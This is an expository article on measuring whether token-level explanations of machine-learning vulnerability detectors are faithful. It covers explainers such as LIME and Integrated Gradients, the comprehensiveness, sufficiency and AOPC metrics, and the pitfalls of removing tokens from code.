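# Checking whether explanations of vulnerability detectors are faithful

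## Detectors, highlighted tokens and what a faithful explanation is

A vulnerability detector is a model that takes a piece of source code and predicts whether it contains a security flaw. It outputs a probability, or a label of "vulnerable" or "safe", without any reasons. A developer who receives a warning about a long function still has to find the flaw, and a researcher who sees a high benchmark score still does not know what the model learned. Both can use an explainer, which scores each token of the input (each name, bracket, operator or keyword) for its part in one prediction. The few highest-scoring tokens are called the highlighted tokens, and tools usually display them as coloured code. The colours look equally persuasive whether or not they describe what the detector does, so they need checking.

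### From source code to a probability

Neural networks take numbers as input, so every detector begins by converting text into vectors, and this conversion determines what information the network can use. In *VulDeePecker*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) described what they believed to be the first detector built on deep learning. Several later studies test explainers on this detector.

VulDeePecker starts from calls to library functions, because many vulnerabilities come from misusing them. For each argument of a call, a data-flow tool collects a slice, which is the set of statements connected with that argument. If the call brings in outside data, as `recv` does when it reads from a socket, the tool traces forward to the statements that the argument affects. For a call such as `strcpy`, which copies a string already in memory, it traces backward to the statements that affect the argument.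 VulDeePecker then merges the slices and drops duplicate lines. Li and colleagues call the result a code gadget, a handful of lines that depend on one another but need not be consecutive. One of their gadgets joins four lines of a program's main function to four lines of the function it calls.

Next, Li and colleagues remove comments and replace the programmer's own names with placeholders such as VAR0 and FUN0, which cuts the vocabulary from 23,464 distinct tokens to 10,480. They then turn the sequence into numbers with word2vec, a tool that learns a vector for each token from the tokens that tend to surround it. The network needs inputs of equal length, which they set at 50 tokens. They pad shorter gadgets and truncate longer ones. To keep the library call, they cut from the beginning if the gadget consists of backward slices and from the end otherwise. The truncation is severe, because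 the 61,638 gadgets in their database hold 6,166,401 tokens, or about 100 each, which is twice the limit.

The remainder goes into a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the sequence in both directions and keeps a memory as it goes. A final layer then outputs the probability of each class. The 2018 system reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 86.6% on buffer errors.

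Later detectors changed how code is represented more than they changed the task. Graph-based detectors keep structure that a flat sequence loses. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) proposed one that joins a function's syntax tree, control flow, data flow and token order in a single graph, passes information between neighbouring nodes and then classifies the whole graph. Transformer detectors such as CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5 split the function into sub-word tokens and process them through attention, which computes weights for each input that determine how much each token draws on every other. These detectors also have a limited input window. In *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) ran these three models with a limit of 512 tokens, and 426 of the roughly one thousand vulnerable test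 functions were too long to fit.

The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) counts the choice of representation and the architecture among the main factors in how well detection works. The representation matters just as much for explanations, because an explainer can only score what the representation keeps.

### Two sources of labelled code

Two datasets recur in the experiments on explainers. One is SARD, the Software Assurance Reference Dataset, which the US standards institute NIST maintains. It includes some production code but consists largely of small test programs written to exhibit a known flaw. Each program is labeled good, bad or mixed, where mixed means that it contains both flawed functions and their patched versions. SARD supplied 9,851 of the 10,691 programs behind VulDeePecker. Its labels seem fairly accurate, since Li and colleagues inspected 1,000 randomly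 chosen gadgets and found six mislabeled. Zhou and colleagues objected to training on such artificial code because it is far simpler than real code and can even contain the word "good" or "bad", which reveals the label.

The Fan dataset, also known as Big-Vul, comes from real projects. Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, followed links from the public CVE register of known vulnerabilities to GitHub repositories and extracted the code changes that repaired each flaw. They gathered 3,754 vulnerabilities of 91 types. The version that Pintore and colleagues used contains 188,636 C and C++ functions, of which 10,900, or about one in seventeen, are vulnerable.

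The datasets also differ in what they mark inside a vulnerable function. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tests ten explainers on seven detectors, distinguishes the triggering line, where the vulnerability takes effect, from the fixing line, which the repair changes. In one SARD program, a copy on line 9 overflows a buffer, but the repair begins at line 3, where the program allocates too little space for it. SARD marks triggering lines. The Fan dataset does not, because it derives its line labels from repairs. Cheng and colleagues warn that some of these labels are wrong, since it is hard to tell from a repair which statements were related to the flaw. Most of the detectors exceeded an F1 score of 90% on SARD, but all seven did much worse on the Fan dataset.

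### How explainers score tokens

An explainer returns one number per input feature, usually positive if the feature counts towards the prediction and negative if it counts against it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compares six explainers on four security systems, including a rebuilt VulDeePecker with an F1 score of 81.9%. It separates white-box methods, which need the network's parameters, from black-box methods, which only need to query the network.

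The simplest white-box method takes the gradient, that is, how fast the output changes when an input value changes slightly. The trouble is saturation: where the output has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for a feature that matters. Integrated Gradients reduces the problem by adding up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$, for instance a vector of zeros, to the actual input $x$. With $f$ as the detector's output, the score of feature $i$ is

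$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps approximates the integral; Warnecke and colleagues used 256 steps for VulDeePecker. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output value and distributes it backward through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total the same in every layer, until each input feature has a share.

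LIME is a black-box method. It makes many copies of the input with randomly chosen entries set to zero, collects the detector's output for each copy and fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The model's coefficients serve as the scores. SHAP does the same but weights the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payout fairly among players.

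Transformers already compute attention weights, so using them as explanations takes almost no extra computation. A token's score is the sum of its weights over the attention heads of a layer. Pintore and colleagues caution that such scores can be unreliable. For graph-based detectors, the best-known explainer is GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the graph's edges so that the prediction on the masked graph carries as much information as possible about the original prediction.

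These methods compute different things, so they may not pick the same tokens, and on code they often don't. Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline and on artificial inputs between the baseline and the code. LIME depends on which altered copies of the code it draws. Attention weights describe how information moves inside one layer, not how the output would change if a token were absent. For VulDeePecker, Warnecke and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring tokens from each of their six explainers and found that every method selected a different set.

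### One buffer overflow, two explanations

An example from the same study shows what the disagreement amounts to. These are its main lines:

```
data = new wchar_t[50];
wchar_t source[100];
wmemset(source, L'C', 100-1);
memmove(data, source, 100*sizeof(wchar_t));
```

The program reserves room for 50 wide characters in `data` and 100 in `source`. The call to `wmemset` fills `source` with the letter C, which is harmless because the 99 letters fit. The call to `memmove` then copies 100 characters into the space for 50 and overwrites the memory after it. VulDeePecker correctly flags the code.

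Integrated Gradients highlights `wmemset` as important for that verdict. LIME highlights `memmove` and gives `wmemset` a negative score, which means it counts against the verdict. The two explanations cannot both be right about the model. Each is right about the quantity it computes, a sum of gradients for Integrated Gradients and a regression coefficient for LIME, but that doesn't help a user who wants to know whether the `wmemset` call pushed this detector towards "vulnerable" or away from it.

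This is not an isolated case. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, trained a detector on the VulDeePecker data and applied three explainers to one sample. For the call `wcscpy`, which copies a wide-character string, one explainer gave a positive score, another a negative score and the third a score near zero.

In the buffer example, the cut to 50 tokens removed nearly all of the statement that reserves `data` from the network's input, leaving only the size and a closing bracket. The preprocessing in the rebuilt system also replaces numbers, so the 50 and the 100 both appear as INT0 in the sequence that Warnecke and colleagues print. The network therefore could not have reached the correct label by comparing the two sizes, although a person reading the original code can see that it copies 100 characters into a space for 50. Warnecke and colleagues warn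 analysts against reading the highlighted number tokens as buffer sizes.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied the vocabulary for this problem by distinguishing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasons.

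A C programmer would probably choose LIME's explanation of the overflow as the better of the two, because the overflow happens at `memmove`. But that choice is based on knowledge of C and doesn't show how the network reached its label. The network might have relied on the `wmemset` call or the semicolons. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality from any test of faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, which show what the model should do, because an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

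Measuring whether explanations help their users does not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model reached its prediction.

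For vulnerability detectors, three questions need separate answers.

- Does the explanation report the model correctly? This is faithfulness, and only the model's behaviour can settle it.
- Does the model rely on the vulnerability? This is a question about the detector, and an explanation helps to answer it only if the explanation is faithful.
- Does the reader find the explanation convincing? This is plausibility, and one finds out by asking readers.

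If Integrated Gradients is right about the buffer example, the detector responded to a harmless call, perhaps because that call often accompanies overflows in the training data. The explanation would look poor to a programmer, but it would be a good one because it exposes a weak detector. If LIME is right instead, the detector at least responded to the call where the damage occurs. But a programmer who accepts LIME's highlights when they are wrong will overestimate what the detector understands.

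Studies of detectors often answer one of these questions and imply an answer to another. Cheng and colleagues measure separately whether an explainer captures the features that the model uses and whether those features fall on lines that matter to the vulnerability. Pintore and colleagues find little overlap between high-scoring lines and vulnerable lines, and conclude that non-vulnerable lines drive the predictions. This conclusion assumes that the scores are faithful. It may well be correct, but a low overlap could also come from a sound detector and a bad explainer.

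When a language model explains its verdict in prose, it is even more tempting to check only whether the explanation is plausible. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports that human raters gave Claude Haiku 4.5's justifications a mean quality score of 1.942 out of 2. This score helps in judging the text a developer will read, but it doesn't show whether the stated reason played any part in the verdict.

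### What it takes for an explanation to be faithful

Faithfulness is defined in terms of a process that nobody can inspect directly, so each test has to measure something observable instead. For scores on individual features, He and colleagues require that the features the explanation identifies be the ones the model relies on for its decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models that explain themselves, proposes a broader criterion. Someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar inputs, which can be tested by comparing an observer's predictions with and without the explanation. In the overflow example, someone who has seen the highlights from Integrated Gradients should be better at predicting how removing the `wmemset` call affects the detector's score.

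Every such stand-in relies on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three behind the tests in use by 2020. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Highlighted tokens depend on the third, which they call linearity and list without endorsing. It assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently.

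Linearity is a questionable assumption for code. The overflow above depends on how two sizes compare, and neither size is dangerous alone. If a detector learned to compare them, a list of separate scores would describe it badly, even if the explainer computed each score carefully. Highlighted tokens can therefore give a poor result for at least two reasons. The explainer may have chosen the wrong tokens, or the model's reasoning may not divide into tokens at all.

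Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be measured in degrees, for a particular model and task or a particular region of inputs, rather than judged as yes or no. An explanation simplifies the model and must lose something, so there is always an input on which the two disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, observes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary with the task and the model. It calls validating these tests an open problem. Any claim that an explainer is faithful to a detector must therefore specify the test, the detector and the data.

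## Removing the highlighted tokens and measuring the change

If a detector's verdict depends on the highlighted tokens, removing them should lower its score, and removing everything else should hardly change it. The most common tests of faithfulness measure these two changes. They don't require a human opinion of the explanation or a correct answer about where the flaw is, the two kinds of evidence that Jacovi and Goldberg excluded.

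### The procedure

The test runs one detector several times on altered copies of the same snippet.

1. Run the detector on the full snippet. Record the class it predicts and the score it gives that class.
2. Rank the tokens by the explainer's scores and take the top $k$.
3. Remove those $k$ tokens and record the new score for the same class.
4. Return to the full snippet, keep only those $k$ tokens and record the score again.
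5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several values of $k$.
6. Repeat everything over a test set and average the results.

Fixing the class in the first step matters most when the detector is wrong. Suppose a detector calls a harmless function vulnerable because it contains `strcpy`. A faithful explanation highlights `strcpy`, and removing it lowers the score for "vulnerable". Someone who tracked the correct label instead would see the score for "safe" rise and might reject a good explanation. The explainer's token scores must also be for the class being tracked. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, note that most studies compute token scores for the top predicted class, but they can also be computed for the model's loss against the correct label, which concerns a different class when the prediction is wrong.

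The sign of a score matters in the second step. A token with a large negative score counts against the verdict, so removing it should raise the detector's score. Tokens should therefore be ranked from the most positive score to the most negative, not by absolute value. Some explanations have already lost the sign by this point. Gradient methods return one number for each dimension of a token's vector (200 per token in the rebuilt VulDeePecker), and these have to be combined into a single score. The mean keeps the sign, although positive and negative dimensions can cancel out. The other usual choice, the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), is never negative, so a token that counts strongly against the verdict can rank beside tokens that count for it.

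The choice between the mean and the norm can change the results a great deal. Zaman and Belinkov tested explainers by checking whether matching words receive similar scores in translations of the same sentence. For Integrated Gradients, the average correlation was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the norm. Their test measures consistency, so the norm may not do better in a removal test. But two studies of Integrated Gradients may be evaluating quite different rankings if one uses the mean and the other uses the norm.

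For the third step, one can delete the tokens, mask them, set their vectors to zero or replace them with others, and the choice can affect the result. Whichever method is used, five values of $k$ require only eleven runs per snippet: one on the full snippet, five without the highlighted tokens and five with only those tokens. Removing each token in turn would take 512 runs for a function that fills the window of a typical transformer detector.

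### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two measurements in a form that later studies adopted. ERASER is a benchmark of seven English text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Let $m(x)_j$ be the score that model $m$ gives the predicted class $j$ on input $x$. Let $r$ be the highlighted tokens and $x \setminus r$ the input without them. Then

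$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Higher comprehensiveness is better, because removing the important tokens should lower the detector's score substantially. Lower sufficiency is better, because the important tokens alone should nearly restore that score. Despite the name, a high sufficiency value means that the highlighted tokens are insufficient.

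In an invented example, a detector gives a snippet a score of 0.92 for "vulnerable". Without the top three tokens the score is 0.35, and with only those three it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12. The explanation does well on both measurements, because comprehensiveness is high and sufficiency is low. If the detector reports everything above 0.5 as vulnerable, removing the three tokens also changes the label to "safe", while keeping only those three leaves it unchanged.

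Other explanations do well on only one of the two measures. In e-SNLI, one of ERASER's datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.437 on this dataset, the highest value for any explainer on any of the seven datasets. Its sufficiency was 0.389, which was better than the other explainers' but still a large loss. Removing the highlighted words lowered the score a lot, but those words alone were not enough to restore it. Code could easily produce the same pattern, since a call to `memmove` is weak evidence of an overflow without the sizes of the buffers. The opposite pattern, a small fall on removal and a good score from the highlighted tokens alone, can arise when other tokens support the same prediction.

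Both values can be negative. As DeYoung and colleagues point out, negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the highlighted tokens were removed, which counts against the explanation. Negative sufficiency means that the highlighted tokens score higher alone than the full input does. Although lower sufficiency is better, a negative value may come from a poor model. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME had a sufficiency of −0.154, but the classifier it explained had an F1 score of only 0.471. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that explainers tend to order tokens poorly, with little difference between them, when the model performs badly. Anyone testing an explainer on a weak vulnerability detector should expect the same difficulty.

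### Averaging over several values of k

A single $k$ gives one point on a curve. Two explainers may agree on the top ten tokens but order them differently, so that one of them has the decisive token first and the other has it tenth. At $k = 10$ they get the same result. To separate them, DeYoung and colleagues adapted a 2016 method for image classifiers, which removes regions of an image in order of importance and records how the output changes. The summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

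$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\bigl(m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\bigr)$$

$B$ is a set of bins, and $r_k$ contains all tokens up to and including bin $k$. ERASER uses five bins: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The sufficiency version is the same, except that $m(r_k)_j$ replaces $m(x \setminus r_k)_j$.

Suppose the invented snippet has 100 tokens, and removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 lowers its score by 0.20, 0.62, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.79, which add up to 3.05. If $k = 0$ stands for the untouched snippet, as it appears to in the formula, it adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor, so the AOPC is 3.05/6 = 0.51. Zaman and Belinkov describe the same metric as an average over the bins, which gives 3.05/5 = 0.61. The choice of divisor does not change the order of the explainers, but absolute values are not comparable between papers that divide differently.

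The AOPC also depends on the detector's initial confidence. A score cannot fall below zero, so a snippet flagged at 0.55 can contribute at most 0.55 to the average, while one flagged at 0.99 can contribute up to 0.99. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, report that recent work, some of it their own, normalises the AOPC for this reason. They also raise a more basic objection to every score in this family. Removing tokens produces inputs unlike the training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because the detector relied on the missing tokens.

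### Descriptive accuracy and the names used for detectors

Warnecke and colleagues arrived at nearly the same measurement, which they call descriptive accuracy. If $r_k$ now stands for the $k$ most relevant features, and removing a feature means setting its value to zero, it is

$$\text{descriptive accuracy} = m(x \setminus r_k)_j$$

Despite its name, this measure is the score that remains after removal, not a share of correct answers. Lower values are therefore better, and in the invented example it is 0.35. Subtracting it from the original score gives comprehensiveness. On one detector and one set of snippets, every explainer starts from the same original scores, so the two measures rank explainers identically at any given $k$. Their rankings can differ across detectors, because a detector that starts with lower scores also ends with lower ones, even if removal changes very little.

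Papers on detectors use another set of names. "Fidelity" or "fidelity+" usually means comprehensiveness, and "fidelity−", a term from work on graph networks, means sufficiency.

| Name | What it measures | Better | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, fidelity, fidelity+ | Fall in score without the highlighted tokens | Higher | 0.57 |
| Sufficiency, fidelity− | Fall in score with only the highlighted tokens | Lower | 0.12 |
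| Descriptive accuracy | Score left without the highlighted tokens | Lower | 0.35 |
| AOPC for comprehensiveness | Average fall over several values of $k$ | Higher | 0.51 |
| Area under the descriptive-accuracy curve | Score left, over a range of $k$ | Lower | – |

Readers comparing two papers have to check their formulas, because the same name can refer to different measures. Some versions of fidelity+ and fidelity− count changed labels instead of measuring changes in score. In the literature on extracting readable rules from networks, "fidelity" means how often the rule and the network give the same label.

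### A fall in score and a flipped label

In the invented example the score fell and the label flipped, but a large drop in score can leave the label unchanged, and a small drop can flip it. At a threshold of 0.5, a snippet that drops from 0.99 to 0.55 is still "vulnerable", while one that drops from 0.52 to 0.48 becomes "safe".

A flipped label means that the detector would not have issued its warning without the removed tokens, which is a change a developer would notice. However, whether the label flips depends on the threshold, and a snippet that scores close to the threshold may flip after losing almost any token. A fall in score does not depend on the threshold and registers partial effects, so it is better for comparing explainers. But equal falls need not represent equal changes inside the network, because the last layer of a classifier compresses large differences into small ones near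 0 and 1. The log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, undo this compression. Falls from 0.99 to 0.90 and from 0.55 to 0.46 are both 0.09, but the first lowers the log-odds by 2.4 and the second by less than 0.4. An explainer may therefore find the tokens that matter most to a very confident detector and still get a small comprehensiveness score.

Averages also hide how the change is spread across snippets. The detector's score can fall by 0.30 on average because every snippet lost 0.30, or because a third of them lost 0.90 and the rest lost nothing. The share of snippets whose predicted label flips helps distinguish the two cases.

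*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency alongside an F1 score based on labels. To compute the F1 score, the tester keeps a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring tokens, masks the rest and compares the model's labels for these reduced inputs with its original predictions. A high F1 means that the highlighted tokens usually reproduce the original label. The score is in effect a label-based version of sufficiency, except that a higher F1 is better, whereas a lower sufficiency score is better. The study uses the weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size. On vulnerability data, where safe functions far outnumber vulnerable ones, the weighted F1 would mainly reflect the predictions of "safe".

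Another label-based measure is the number of important tokens that must be erased before the prediction flips. DeYoung and colleagues mention it as an alternative that takes more computation. It avoids choosing $k$ in advance, and a developer can interpret it directly, but it is undefined for a snippet whose label never flips.

### Choosing k for snippets of different length

ERASER sets $k$ for each dataset to the average length of the passages that human annotators marked, so the test removes about as much text as a person would cite. Zaman and Belinkov object that $k$ is hard to set this way without such annotations, and that scores from datasets with different values of $k$ are not comparable. The first objection applies to SARD and the Fan dataset, which mark lines or repairs rather than the tokens a person would give as a reason.

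Another option is to set $k$ to the number of tokens a user is likely to inspect. Warnecke and colleagues compared the top ten features for most of their systems because an expert typically inspects about that many. Ten tokens are a fifth of a 50-token VulDeePecker input but only 2% of a 512-token input. A low comprehensiveness score at $k = 10$ on the longer input may simply mean that the detector uses more than ten tokens.

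Percentages adjust for length but cause difficulties at both ends of the scale:

| Share removed | Tokens in a 50-token input | Tokens in a 512-token input |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 26 |
| 10% | 5 | 51 |
| 20% | 10 | 102 |
| 50% | 25 | 256 |

On short inputs, the smallest bin holds less than one token, so the result depends on rounding. This may explain part of LIME's weak sufficiency on e-SNLI, where inputs average 16 tokens and the top 5% is one word at most. On long inputs, the larger bins hold more tokens than a developer would accept as an explanation. In a 512-token function, the 20% bin highlights 102 tokens, which few people would read, and removing the 50% bin deletes 256, leaving something that hardly resembles code. If explainers differ only in these two bins, the difference is of little use to a developer who will see ten tokens.

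Padding and truncation complicate the choice of how many tokens to remove. If VulDeePecker has padded a short gadget, a percentage of the full 50 tokens overstates how much code there is to remove. Tokens beyond the cut-off cannot affect the score, so the ranking should cover only the tokens that the detector received. Reporting the curve, with the actual number of tokens at each point, avoids most of these problems. If a study reports the result at only one $k$, choosing that $k$ before seeing the scores prevents anyone from picking the value that favours a particular explainer.

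### Results on VulDeePecker and on code transformers

Warnecke and colleagues published the best-known removal results for a vulnerability detector in 2019. In their rebuilt version of VulDeePecker, they replaced the most relevant tokens one by one with vectors of zeros and averaged the detector's remaining scores. They tested six explainers: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. LEMNA is a black-box method designed for security systems. Like LIME, it fits a simple model to the detector's outputs on altered copies of the input, but it uses a weighted mixture of linear models and a constraint that favours similar scores for neighbouring tokens.

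They also measured sparsity, which is how strongly an explainer concentrates its scores on a few tokens. They scaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1, then calculated the share of scores within each distance of zero, from 0 to 1. The area under the curve of these shares against distance is large if most tokens score close to zero.

| Explainer | Area under the descriptive-accuracy curve (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is sparser) |
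|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.745 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.574 | 0.839 |
| LRP | 0.625 | 0.827 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 | 0.416 |
| Gradients | 0.856 | 0.816 |
| SHAP | 0.869 | 0.813 |

Removing the tokens that LIME, Integrated Gradients or LRP rank highest lowers the detector's score much faster than removing those that SHAP or the plain gradient rank highest, with LEMNA in between. The gap of 0.003 between LIME and Integrated Gradients is too small to rank one above the other. SHAP concentrates its scores on a few tokens, but evidently not on the ones the detector needs most, so sparsity alone is not a good reason to choose an explainer. LEMNA's weakness is that it gives high scores to a large part of the snippet.

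Warnecke and colleagues attribute the overall advantage of white-box methods to their access to the network's internal information. On VulDeePecker, this can be only part of the reason, because the plain gradient, a white-box method, comes second to last, while LIME, which has no such access, comes first. LIME's success also did not extend to the other systems in the study, so an explainer that does well on one detector may fail on another. On DAMD, a network that classifies Android bytecode, LIME's area was 0.919, compared with 0.499 for Integrated Gradients. Removing the instructions LIME chose barely affected the score.

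LIME and Integrated Gradients have almost equal areas, even though they select different tokens and give opposite explanations of `wmemset` in the buffer overflow example. Apparently several different sets of tokens can each lower this detector's score when removed together, so a good result does not identify one correct explanation. An average over many snippets also cannot show which method is right about `wmemset`. Testing that would require removing the `wmemset` call from that particular snippet and checking whether the score for "vulnerable" goes down, as Integrated Gradients implies, or up, as LIME implies.

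These results concern an LSTM with an input of 50 tokens, but transformers have since become common in research on detectors. Roy, Roy and Roy (2026) propose an explainer called CoScoreX and compare it with six established ones on four transformer models. Their paper, *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?*, was presented at the software engineering conference EASE in June 2026. CoScoreX scores a token by combining information about semantically similar neighbours with information from the opposite class. The comparison uses two metrics from ERASER, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

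Roy and colleagues add statistical tests, which are needed to interpret a gap like 0.003. The Friedman test ranks all explainers on each case and checks whether their average ranks differ more than they would by chance. The Wilcoxon test normally compares two explainers through their paired differences, which suits this setting because every explainer is given the same inputs. A dominance analysis usually measures how often one method's value beats another's. It is a useful supplement because, with thousands of snippets, even a negligible difference can be statistically significant.

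According to the abstract, Roy and colleagues found CoScoreX competitive and stable across models and tasks, and particularly good at finding small sets of tokens that suffice for the prediction. "Competitive" does not mean that CoScoreX scored best on both metrics. The abstract gives no scores and does not name the tasks, so vulnerability detection may not have been one of them. The study is therefore evidence about code transformers in general, and it can neither confirm nor overturn the ranking on VulDeePecker. The limitations they list include CoScoreX's dependence on embeddings, the similarity between their datasets and the narrow scope of metrics that rely on masking.

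### When the detector predicts "safe"

Removing tokens suits a prediction of "vulnerable", which usually depends on something in the code. A prediction of "safe" may also depend on something in the code, such as a check that an index stays within its array. If the detector uses that check, deleting it should lower the score for "safe", so the test works. But a function may also look safe because it contains no risky call, pointer arithmetic or outside input, in which case there is nothing to remove.

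In that second case both measurements are meaningless. Suppose a detector gives a short function a score of 0.95 for "safe". The score is 0.94 without the top three tokens and 0.96 with only those three. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.01, which looks very poor, and sufficiency is −0.01, which looks very good. Almost any three tokens would have given the same two numbers, because the function contains nothing dangerous with or without them.

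Warnecke and colleagues found this asymmetry with explainers that alter the input at random. These explainers need some of the altered copies to change class, or they have no differences to learn from. With Drebin+, an Android malware detector, only 31% of the benign apps had at least 5% of their altered copies classified as malicious. More than 65% of the whole dataset received degenerate explanations, and for one benign app SHAP returned only zeros. They attribute this to a few features making an app malicious while a great many make it benign, so setting the malicious features to zero changes the classification, but setting benign ones to zero usually does not. The figures are for malware, and the problem was less severe on VulDeePecker, but the reasoning applies to any detector that defaults to "safe".

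A default of "safe" also inflates the explainer's results on vulnerable code. If a detector labels a nearly empty input "safe", removing enough of a vulnerable snippet will flip its label regardless of which tokens go first. It helps to run the detector once with every token removed, to find the score at which the curve will end. Removing randomly chosen tokens for comparison then shows how much of the fall comes from the explainer's choice.

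If a single average covers both predicted classes, the result depends on the balance of classes in the dataset. About three quarters of the gadgets behind the rebuilt VulDeePecker are not vulnerable, and the Fan dataset is even more unbalanced. Suppose an explainer's comprehensiveness is 0.50 on functions that the detector calls vulnerable and 0.01 on those it calls safe. On a test set as unbalanced as the Fan dataset, with one vulnerable prediction in seventeen, the average is 0.04, and the explainer looks useless even though it does well on the predictions that a developer will read. Reporting a separate average for each predicted class avoids this problem. Testing a verdict that rests on the absence of something requires adding the missing code, such as an unchecked copy into a small buffer, and checking whether the score for "safe" falls.

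## Choosing how to remove a token and what to compare with

Cai and colleagues raise the main objection to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which is that a snippet with tokens missing is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the detector's training data. How far it departs from that data depends on the removal operator, the method used to remove a token. A random control repeats the test on an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, which shows how much of the change in score any removal would have caused.

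### What a missing token does to code

A small deletion often stops code from parsing. Deleting the call from `data = malloc(50);` leaves `data = ;`, and deleting only the opening bracket leaves `data = malloc 50);`. A C compiler rejects both. But deleting the name `memmove` from the buffer overflow discussed earlier leaves `(data, source, 100*sizeof(wchar_t));`, which is still legal C, though it only evaluates three expressions and copies nothing. A fall in score therefore doesn't show by itself whether the token mattered to the verdict or whether deleting it merely broke the syntax.

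Removing a token can break the code's syntax, and how much this matters depends on the detector. Devign needs a syntax tree, and code that doesn't parse may yield a distorted tree or none. VulDeePecker takes a plain sequence of tokens, and its training data already contains many statements cut off at the 50-token limit. So whether a snippet compiles is only a rough guide to whether it resembles the detector's training data.

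Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be on photographs. Their image classifier labeled 76.68% of the test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. A new network trained on images with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels evidently held most of the information, so the first network failed mainly because its training had included no such images.

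Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs strengthening. They point out that, for one trained model, replacing the tokens clearly caused the fall in score. But people expect the result to reflect what the model learned from its data, and on unfamiliar input the output also depends on the random starting weights and the training settings. In their example, someone trains a classifier on single words and then tests it by swapping each word for a mask token. Every comparison uses the model's output for the mask, which no training example shaped. By the same reasoning, two detectors that agree on all ordinary code could give different comprehensiveness scores for the same highlighted tokens, only because their training began from different random numbers.

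### Deleting, zeroing and masking

Deletion introduces no artificial symbol, but it shifts everything after the gap and joins tokens that aren't normally adjacent. If the tester deletes tokens before the detector cuts a function to 512 tokens, code from beyond the cut moves into the input, so both the deleted tokens and the added code affect the score. Deleting after the cut avoids this.

Replacing a token with a zero vector keeps every other token in its place, which helps with detectors that depend on position. Warnecke and colleagues used this method for VulDeePecker. But no real token has a vector of zeros, and a detector that pads short inputs with zeros is trained on them only at the edge of the sequence. The choice may also favour certain explainers. LIME, SHAP and often Integrated Gradients also use zeros, so a test with zeros measures much the same change that these methods estimate.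 This advantage can't be decisive, since SHAP came last on VulDeePecker.

Mask tokens suit models such as CodeBERT, which are pretrained partly to fill in masked tokens. But fine-tuning such a model as a detector normally uses complete code, so the detector doesn't learn how to label functions that contain masks. A variant keeps the text unchanged and blocks attention to the chosen tokens, so that the other tokens can't use information from them.

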